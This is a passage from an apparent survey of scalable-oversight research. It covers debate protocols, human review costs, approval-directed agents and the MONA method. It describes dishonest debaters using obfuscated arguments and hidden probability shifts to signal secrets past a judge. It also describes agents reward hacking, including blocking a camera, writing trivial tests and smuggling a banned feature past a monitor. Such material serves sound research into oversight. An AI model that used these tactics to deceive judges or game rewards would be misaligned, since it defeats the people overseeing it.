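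Suppose two debaters disagree about a computation with a billion steps. The judge reads 33 bits, but 30 of them only give the location of the disputed step, which a person could take in at a glance as a page and line number. The number of human judgments needed depends on the disputed step. It is zero if the step is arithmetic that a program can check, one if it requires a clear-cut decision from a person, and possibly millions if people's answers vary.

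Neither count includes the time each judgment takes. Deciding whether a sentence is ambiguous may take three minutes and assessing a liability clause an hour, but each counts as one query. The theory assumes that debaters can keep reducing a dispute until a person can judge what remains, but it includes no estimate of how long that last judgment takes.

Debate also assumes that the human judges correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that oversight protocols rely on one human to give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask, but experts may disagree about some subtasks however finely a protocol divides the work. For example, they may disagree about how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In doubly-efficient debate, however, human judgment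 defines the correct answer, so the protocol cannot detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works when Bob can redo Alice's computation and see where hers differs from his. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a kind of argument where he can't do this. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims that must all hold, divides each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels. One of the million statements at the bottom is false, but neither debater knows which.

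Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but he has to guess which branch contains the error. He guesses correctly one time in ten at each level, so he reaches the false statement in one debate out of a million, and Alice almost always wins. Her argument is an obfuscated argument, a dishonest argument that is easy to produce but whose flaw is very hard to find. Such arguments contradict debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

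Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, divides the claim as before, and Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Bob gives each of ten independent subclaims a 90% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 35%, so he can doubt the whole claim without finding the flaw. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong.

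This makes winning harder for an honest prover, who also has to overcome Bob's doubts. She can always win only if she can divide the claim in a stable way, so that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion, and can solve the resulting subproblems. The paper's example is a proposed software change. Bob may doubt that any single test proves the code correct, so Alice has to supply enough tests that together they make its correctness likely.

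The guarantee against a dishonest prover is also limited, because the honest estimator wins on average over many questions, not on every one. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover, but its winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on the prover's.

### Stable and fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two limitations with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, Bob can show this and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges the one statement that remains.

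Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. She claims that 66 do. If the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one by picking a paper from her list at random. If she had claimed only 50, a single wrong paper would be enough to remove the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%.

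Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false subclaim, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d). The table applies this to six levels, each resting on a majority of 99 subclaims.

| Subclaims Alice says are true, out of 99 | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
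| 99 | 2.0 | 1 in 60 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 in 16 billion |

With 66 out of 99 at each level, about 10,300 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability, which would cost $31,000 at $3 per judgment. Checking every statement at the bottom of the tree would take 940 billion judgments.

On every individual question, honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

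Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. In the example, any such protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least about 3,100 queries. This limit counts Bob's and the judge's queries together. If Bob can predict human judgments accurately, he can do most of the search himself, using computing time instead of human time.

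The rule against fragile arguments also imposes a capability ceiling. If the only argument for a true claim has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100 and an honest Alice may lose. Li and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if any one judgment is wrong. This defense is reasonable for a literature review, but less so for a safety argument in which every component must work.

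### Protocols with a single prover

Debate needs a second AI system about as capable as the first, and one of the two must tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines when the judge can manage with only one system, which may be dishonest.

A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof of this theorem relies on knowing the exact code of the computation, and human judgment has no code to inspect. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for all computations that consult a black box such as human judgment. If any one of a thousand human judgments could change the result, a verifier who skips some of them might miss the one that is wrong.

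Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by restricting the problem in two ways. One is to require that the computation be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. A false result then requires more than that fraction to be wrong, so random checks are likely to find an error. If more than 1% are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one error with 95% probability. The protocols make the prover commit to the full list of questions and answers before it learns which judgments the verifier will check, so that it cannot change its answers afterward. If the prover has limited computing power, the number of human judgments needed is of order 1/ε.

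The other restriction is on the source of the judgments. If that source behaves like a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough, because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong in one place is wrong in many. Developers can encode a database as such a polynomial, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgment to behave like one.

Chen and colleagues argue that important results should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that designers can add robustness by asking several people the same question. According to Li and colleagues, this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. A second debater therefore helps most when the argument is fragile and the second debater can redo all of it. In the example with a thousand judgments, a second debater who has made the same predictions can point directly to the wrong one.

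### Truthful debaters with another aim

Even when a protocol makes lying a losing strategy, debaters have some choice about which true things to say. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked the judge to consider.

In the protocol for noisy judgments, Alice states a probability at each step and small inaccuracies are allowed, so she can signal a hidden fact by shifting each probability slightly up or down. If each shift is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning changes by less than two percentage points. The information she reveals grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. With K = 1, the limit on each shift is 1/2,400, so she would need a transcript of around six million steps, ignoring constants,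 to reveal most of a yes-or-no secret.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a small bias that persists over many steps. A window of 100 steps can reveal biases about a tenth as large, but the judge has to estimate the true probability at every step. If each estimate takes as many samples as one disputed step did before, the number of queries rises a hundredfold. The check also covers only this way of sending a hidden message, so it would not stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing its evidence selectively.

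### When the human checker makes mistakes

In most of these theorems, the judge is an algorithm that follows the rules perfectly and the human supplies correct answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who carries out the checks and sometimes gets them wrong. The person questions one language model about its claim, with no second debater, and accepts the claim after enough successful checks or rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

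Suppose a model claims to have produced a conference schedule without conflicts, and a reviewer checks randomly chosen requirements against the room and speaker records. If 5% of the requirements are violated, the schedule has about a 5% chance of passing 59 checks. But if the reviewer also misreads a correct entry 1% of the time, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59. With an error rate of 0.1%, its chance is 94%.

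Each additional check lowers the chance that a false claim passes but raises the chance that a true claim fails. For some combinations of error rates and time limits, no number of checks meets the targets for both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both that hold even if the model adapts its answers to the reviewer's questions. The designers have to supply the underlying error rates.

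Smaller checks can help if they are sufficiently easier to get right. For example, a reviewer can check a claimed product of two large matrices by testing it with random vectors instead of multiplying the matrices. Each test misses an error at most half the time, so five tests, carried out correctly, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. In this example, the five tests meet the error targets while a direct multiplication with the same total effort does not, but Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each task instead of measuring it. Their simulations also provide no human error rates, because they used a second language model as the reviewer.

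### How many debates training would take

The counts so far are for a single debate, but developers who train with debate would have to run many. At one $3 judgment per debate, a million debates would cost $3 million. Training is also slow when the protocol rarely catches lies, because few debates penalize lying. In the example with 66 subclaims out of 99, a debater who lied every time might lose only one debate in 3,400.

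Lechner and colleagues point out that previous theory mostly took the judge's standards as known and ignored how debaters would learn them. In their model, the debaters start with a set of possible judges and receive one verdict after each debate, but never see the correct answer. The measure of success is the total number of wrong answers Alice proposes during training.

Rewarding debaters for winning can fail completely in this setting. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. The judge always gives the correct verdict after the first argument, but agrees with whatever Bob says after the second. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and Bob echoes her, the judge approves, so she has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. This happens a quarter of the time.

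Bob has no incentive to do better, because in the worst case he loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not penalising him for debates that nobody in his position could have won. This reduces the expected number of wrong answers in the example from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

In another example, even this fix leaves Alice wrong in half of the rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But they assume that cooperative debaters argue in good faith, and debate originally included an opponent because developers might not be able to rely on that.

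Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes here than in ordinary machine learning. Let d now be the number of mistakes the best cooperative learner makes in the worst case when every verdict is right. With k wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes, and a randomised method makes at most 16kd on average. Suppose d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of 100,000 debates, so k is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the learner would make about 10,000 mistakes, which is 10% of its answers. An ordinary learner that saw the labels would make about 1,100 with the same d and 1,000 wrong labels.

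These results limit how many mistakes the learner makes, but not how many debates it takes to make them. A learner with at most ten mistakes left could answer a million questions correctly before making the last one. Because the learner never sees the correct answers, nobody can tell from the verdicts alone when it has made its last mistake.

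## How much human labour oversight takes in practice

The query counts so far come from theorems, simulations and small experiments. Researchers and companies have also recorded how much human work they used to train AI systems and to check them in deployment. They measured the training work in comparisons and hours. For deployment, they mostly recorded how often a person looked at the work, and rarely how long the person took or how many errors got through.

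### Preference comparisons in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the usual reward. A person watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better one. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single moments and taught the agent much more.

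People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. According to the paper, most of the standard tasks took fifteen minutes to five hours of a non-expert's time, and new behaviours such as a backflip took about an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback. Choosing between two clips gives at most one bit, so that means roughly 900 comparisons at about four seconds each. At the $60 an hour used in earlier examples, the backflip cost $60 in human labour. Feedback on every interaction would have taken a thousand times as long, or about six months of full-time work.

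### How a reward model replaces most queries

The saving comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the person's choices and then scores everything the agent does. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the method. The model gives each moment of a clip a reward, and the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the one the person prefers. In the usual formula,

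probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the two totals. If clip A's total is 2 points higher, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. To avoid wasting queries, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained several reward models and asked the person about the clips on which their predictions varied most.

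A reward model adds its own errors to the person's. It is trained on only a small sample of behaviour, and an agent trained to maximize its score will tend to find behaviour that it wrongly scores highly. The 2017 experiments reduced this problem by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that the person could see the agent's new behaviour and rate it lower. Developers therefore can't always make all their training queries in advance.

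Demonstrations can reduce the number of queries further. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent had recordings of human play from the start, and people compared clips as training went on. According to the 2019 survey, the method also automatically counted a human clip as better than any clip of the agent. These automatic comparisons require no further human time, but they are wrong whenever the agent plays better than the demonstrator.

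### Blocking catastrophic actions

A reward model learns from mistakes the agent has already made, so it cannot help when even one mistake is unacceptable. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. After four hours, a model trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the system prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent kept causing catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about avoiding them.

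Saunders and colleagues then extrapolated to harder environments and concluded that the human labour required would be infeasible. One reason the labour can grow so quickly is that a blocker needs examples of catastrophic attempts, and a person may have to watch a long time to see one. Suppose the blocker needs 1,000 examples and the person checks one action per second. If the agent makes one attempt in every 10,000 actions, collecting the examples takes about 2,800 hours. If it makes only one attempt per million actions, collecting them takes about 280,000 hours, so training a blocker takes more labour when the agent is more careful.

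*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simpler arrangement for small environments. A program records each action the person blocks and the situation it occurred in, and the person can stop watching once the list is complete. In a larger environment, the number of catastrophic actions is unlimited, so the program has to generalise to cases the person never saw.

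A learned blocker's errors are also harder to tolerate than a reward model's. If the blocker misses one catastrophic action in a thousand and the agent attempts 10,000 of them, we should expect ten catastrophes. An overly cautious blocker avoids this but also forbids useful actions.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

Developers of language models have since handed many of the comparisons to AI. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles and a language model uses them to decide which of two answers is less harmful. In the original work, people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

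People then spend more of their effort writing the principles and checking a sample of the labels. At four seconds each, a million comparisons would take a person about 1,100 hours, while an audit of one in a hundred would take about 11. Reading real answers takes longer than watching a clip of a backflip, but the audit would still take one hundredth of the time.

The main drawback of labelling with a model is that mistakes become more uniform. Human raters' random slips partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas a model's slight bias towards long answers affects the whole dataset. An audit of 10,000 labels can show, to within about half a percentage point, how often people disagree with the model, but not who is right. Like any spot check, it is also likely to miss rare failures.

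For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners how they evaluate their deployed AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 39% did both. In separate interviews, every team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. Some of these teams had experts review the cases where the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

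Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used an existing model for their agents without further training, so they needed no training labels. Their human effort went into writing instructions, testing and checking.

### How far deployed agents go before a person steps in

In the same survey, 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Pan and colleagues collected 306 responses between July and October 2025, kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use, and received 60 answers to this question. Sampling error alone gives the 68% figure a range of about 56% to 80%. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

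The figure counts agents, so one with a million users counts the same as one with a hundred. It also predates a year of rapid improvement in AI models. But the interviews suggest the limits were deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely, and they gave reliability as a main reason.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a newer figure for much longer tasks. Among OpenAI researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

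"At least one" could mean one or twenty, and OpenAI does not say how long the interventions lasted. If a task would take a person six hours, a single ten-minute intervention would take less than 3% of that time. Most of these interventions were probably meant to help the agent succeed rather than to check that it was safe.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Even if the researchers had spent all their time supervising, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

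### How much review a reliability target requires

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits to measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. In one type of case, the agent reads an intensive-care patient's records and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence.

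Verdicts below a confidence threshold go to a person, and the rest stand without review. Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified for a 76% target only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To qualify, Sonnet 5 had to send 111 of the 375 test cases (29.6%) to a person, and GPT-5.4 had to send 147 (39.2%). If each review took a $300-an-hour specialist half an hour, it would add $44 to the average cost of a case for Sonnet 5 and $59 for GPT-5.4.

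The difference is due to how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
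|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |

Comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus was better at judging its own answers than MiniMax-M3 was, but needed nearly twice as much human review. Systems state their confidence in round numbers, so only a few thresholds are available, and the nearest one for Qwen-3.7-Plus gave much higher reliability than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

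Chatrath and colleagues used hypothetical reviewers, who they assumed would resolve 90% of the referred cases correctly, so the results measure the amount of review but not its quality. If real reviewers resolved 75% correctly, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. That rate is plausible because the referred cases are likely to be harder than average.

The assumption also affects the results at higher targets. Every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person by the time the target reached 85%. But the researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, which raised the 85% target to 90%, the most the assumed reviewers could achieve.

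Many errors would go unreviewed by a person even with the qualified systems. Based on the published figures, wrong verdicts accepted without review would make up about 11% of all cases handled by Sonnet 5 and about 13% of those handled by GPT-5.4.

### Code review at one company

Software development has some of the most detailed records of real human review. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

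The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they used other developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

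Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many. The company's review practice changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
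| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number with no human review grew faster. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 by the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 390 to about 650, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

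After allowing for size, changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They were no less likely to get a human review, so review coverage fell for both human-written and AI-written changes.

### Review in other organisations

Wider data show a similar decline in the depth of review, but are less clear on whether AI-written changes get less review than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and reports that comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request. Pull requests with detectable AI involvement were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted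 by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

The evidence on effort per change is also mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes written by AI agents were completed faster on average than human ones, the reverse of what He and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because developers give agents simpler and better-defined work. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and adjusted for size, which removes some but not all of this difference.

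Automated review does not remove the human work either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to help them understand changes or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The survey found no sign that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes, though the correlations could also arise because teams with too much to review have more reason to adopt AI review.

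### Whether reviewers miss more as volume rises

A falling share of written comments suggests less careful review, but reviewers may simply have had less to criticise. He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had fallen and found none. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They note that these measures miss many defects, production incidents and long-term maintenance problems, and that the company may have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written. The results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out a gradual one.

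*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people failed to notice wrong outputs or introduced new errors when they intervened. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

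None of these results measures how the rate of missed errors changes when one reviewer's workload doubles. To measure that, a company could plant known errors in a sample of changes and count how many of those errors reviewers catch at different workloads. Approval rates can't replace this test, because a reviewer who approves everything without checking has the same approval rate as one who checks everything and finds it sound.

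### Which theoretical counts these figures can test

The 2017 comparisons are training queries, and their nearest theoretical counterpart is the minimum amount of information that Marklund and colleagues prove a safe objective must contain. The backflip took 900 comparisons, or 900 bits, while the example calculated earlier from their theorem needed at least 2.3 billion bits. The two figures are compatible because a failed backflip in a simulator does no harm, and because the reward model could apply what it learned from one clip to similar movements, a kind of generalization that the theorem's assumptions exclude. For the same reasons, 900 comparisons is a poor guide to what a dangerous system would need.

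The four hours of human oversight in *Trial without Error* are closer to the query counts for agents that ask for help, since both schemes aim to prevent catastrophes while an agent learns. But Kosoy's advisor acts only on request, while Saunders and colleagues' overseer watched continuously to block bad actions, so the four hours also include watching every safe action. The learned blocker that then replaced the overseer came with no guarantee.

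The overhead formula can use the review shares from the clinical audits directly as the number of queries per task, but the time per review has to come from elsewhere. The shares are harder to compare with the theorems in which queries grow more slowly than the number of steps. At a fixed share of 29.6%, a million cases need 296,000 reviews and ten million need 2.96 million. This linear growth does not contradict the theorems, because the audit systems do not learn from their reviewers. The targets are also very different. An agent that is wrong in almost one case in four could meet the 76% target, but it would be useless where a single error is catastrophic.

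The ten-step figure is a maximum interval between interventions, with no task length given, and OpenAI's intervention figure is the share of tasks with any intervention, so neither is a query count. The experiments described in earlier sections are still the nearest measurements for amplification and quantilization, because none of these deployed systems uses either method.

Code review most resembles debate when an AI reviewer objects to an AI-written change and a person decides whether the objection is valid. However, the person usually reads much more than one disputed step, and the studies do not describe training the two systems against each other on the person's verdicts, so the debate theorems do not apply to current code review. Companies could still record how long people take to settle each objection and how often colleagues agree, the two quantities that debate theory does not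 specify.

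## Whether a system can outperform what its overseer can endorse

Measuring human effort doesn't show how good a system's work can become when a person has to demonstrate or approve it. We can compare the capability ceilings of different schemes directly using a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, based on DeepMind's data. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

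Google also gives odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won. Strong players find moves of this kind, but very rarely. Google does not explain how DeepMind calculated the odds, so the figure is only a rough guide to how unusual the move was.

### One rare move under five schemes

Suppose a strong player would choose the winning move in a given position once in 10,000 attempts. The table shows how often a system would play that move under each scheme.

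| Scheme | How often the system plays the move | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 time in 10,000 | The model of the player is accurate |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | At most 1 time in 100 | The stated utility ranks the move in the top 1% |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Nearly every time, after learning | The advisor plays the move often enough for the agent to learn its value |
| Approval training | Every time or never | The overseer does or does not see the move's merit in advance |
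| Debate | Every time | The judge can tell which debater's refutations succeed |

Designers would have to lower q to 1/10,000 for the quantilizer to play the move every time. It could then also play an equally rare blunder every time, if the stated utility mistakenly ranked that blunder first.

A delegative agent needs its advisor to play the move first. If the agent delegates in this position 10,000 times, the advisor has a 63% chance of playing it at least once. Kosoy's ε must also be below 1/10,000, which raises the delegation figure in the earlier ten-action example about a hundredfold, to roughly 590 million.

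In a debate, two systems would play on from the move until the judge could count the score, as in the earlier AlphaZero example. If each turn offered ten plausible moves, a full analysis 100 turns deep would cover 10^100 lines of play, but the debate would follow only one of them. Go suits debate unusually well because every game ends with a score that a beginner can count.

### Approval-directed agents

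In 2014, Christiano proposed agents that choose actions by predicted approval instead of pursuing a goal. The agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer would consider good, even when it calculates that other moves are better.

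The overseer's ratings have to reflect the stakes. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it believes has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent expects the overseer to know whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating.

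Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in a stated goal. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to hide the problem. But an action must look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

If people could approve only what they could have thought of themselves, limiting an agent to what its overseer can endorse would make it little better than the overseer. The design therefore relies on judging being easier than doing. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people are better at evaluating arguments presented to them than their own. People can also check some results without knowing how they were achieved, such as whether a robot has landed a backflip, which Zhang and colleagues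 call verifiability without transparency.

The overseer can also become more capable along with the agent, as in amplification. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, each agent oversees a slightly smarter one until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agents' intelligence.

Christiano adds that an agent built from many approval-directed parts could make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand. This raises the capability ceiling, but it is also open to Yudkowsky's objection to amplification, that safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole.

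### Merit that the overseer cannot see

Judging an action is no longer easier than choosing it when its merit depends on knowledge the overseer cannot access. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program improved by playing against different versions of itself thousands of times. Nobody could have summed up that experience in a few sentences for commentators on its games. A medical system might recommend an unusual dose because of a faint pattern across millions of patient records, and a doctor reviewing the recommendation would see only the dose.

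Asking the system to explain itself does not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

The doctor could instead rely on the system's track record. If its unusual doses have helped patients before, the doctor has reason to approve the next one without understanding it. But by the same reasoning, the doctor would also reward a system that had learned to make results look good, because the doctor is judging recorded outcomes rather than the merits of the action.

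More expert help avoids this problem when an action's merit can be discovered in advance. A research team could spend weeks on one proposal with help from other AI systems. Move 37 may have been such a case, since people came to understand it after the game. But analysis cannot help if the evidence does not exist until someone tries the action.

Designers can also forgo actions that people cannot understand. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes that capable systems ask for human approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits before approving it. Under this rule, AlphaGo could have played move 37 only after convincing a person who probably thought it was a blunder.

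*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains why giving up such moves may be worthwhile. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so any strategy that reliably wins is a good one, however strange it looks. When the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score could be a real discovery, or it could have reached a situation where the reward no longer measures what people want. *MONA* argues that we cannot assume people can tell the two apart.

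### How MONA works

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind for preventing multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several steps, none of them enough alone, to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

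ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: maximize r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is the discount factor. The approval, a₁, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects, which the overseer must make without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps looked useful to the overseer.

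One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15. The intended solution earns 0.95 points and the hack earns 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 points for the step that blocks the camera, and the points that step makes possible later do not count. The agent would learn to take the step only if the overseer approved of it, and even an overseer who does not know that the hack exists has no reason to think that blocking the camera is useful.

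Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step, for example by making a poor action look promising.

### What MONA prevented and what it gave up

Two other environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. In ten training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that made the coding easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

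The other task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

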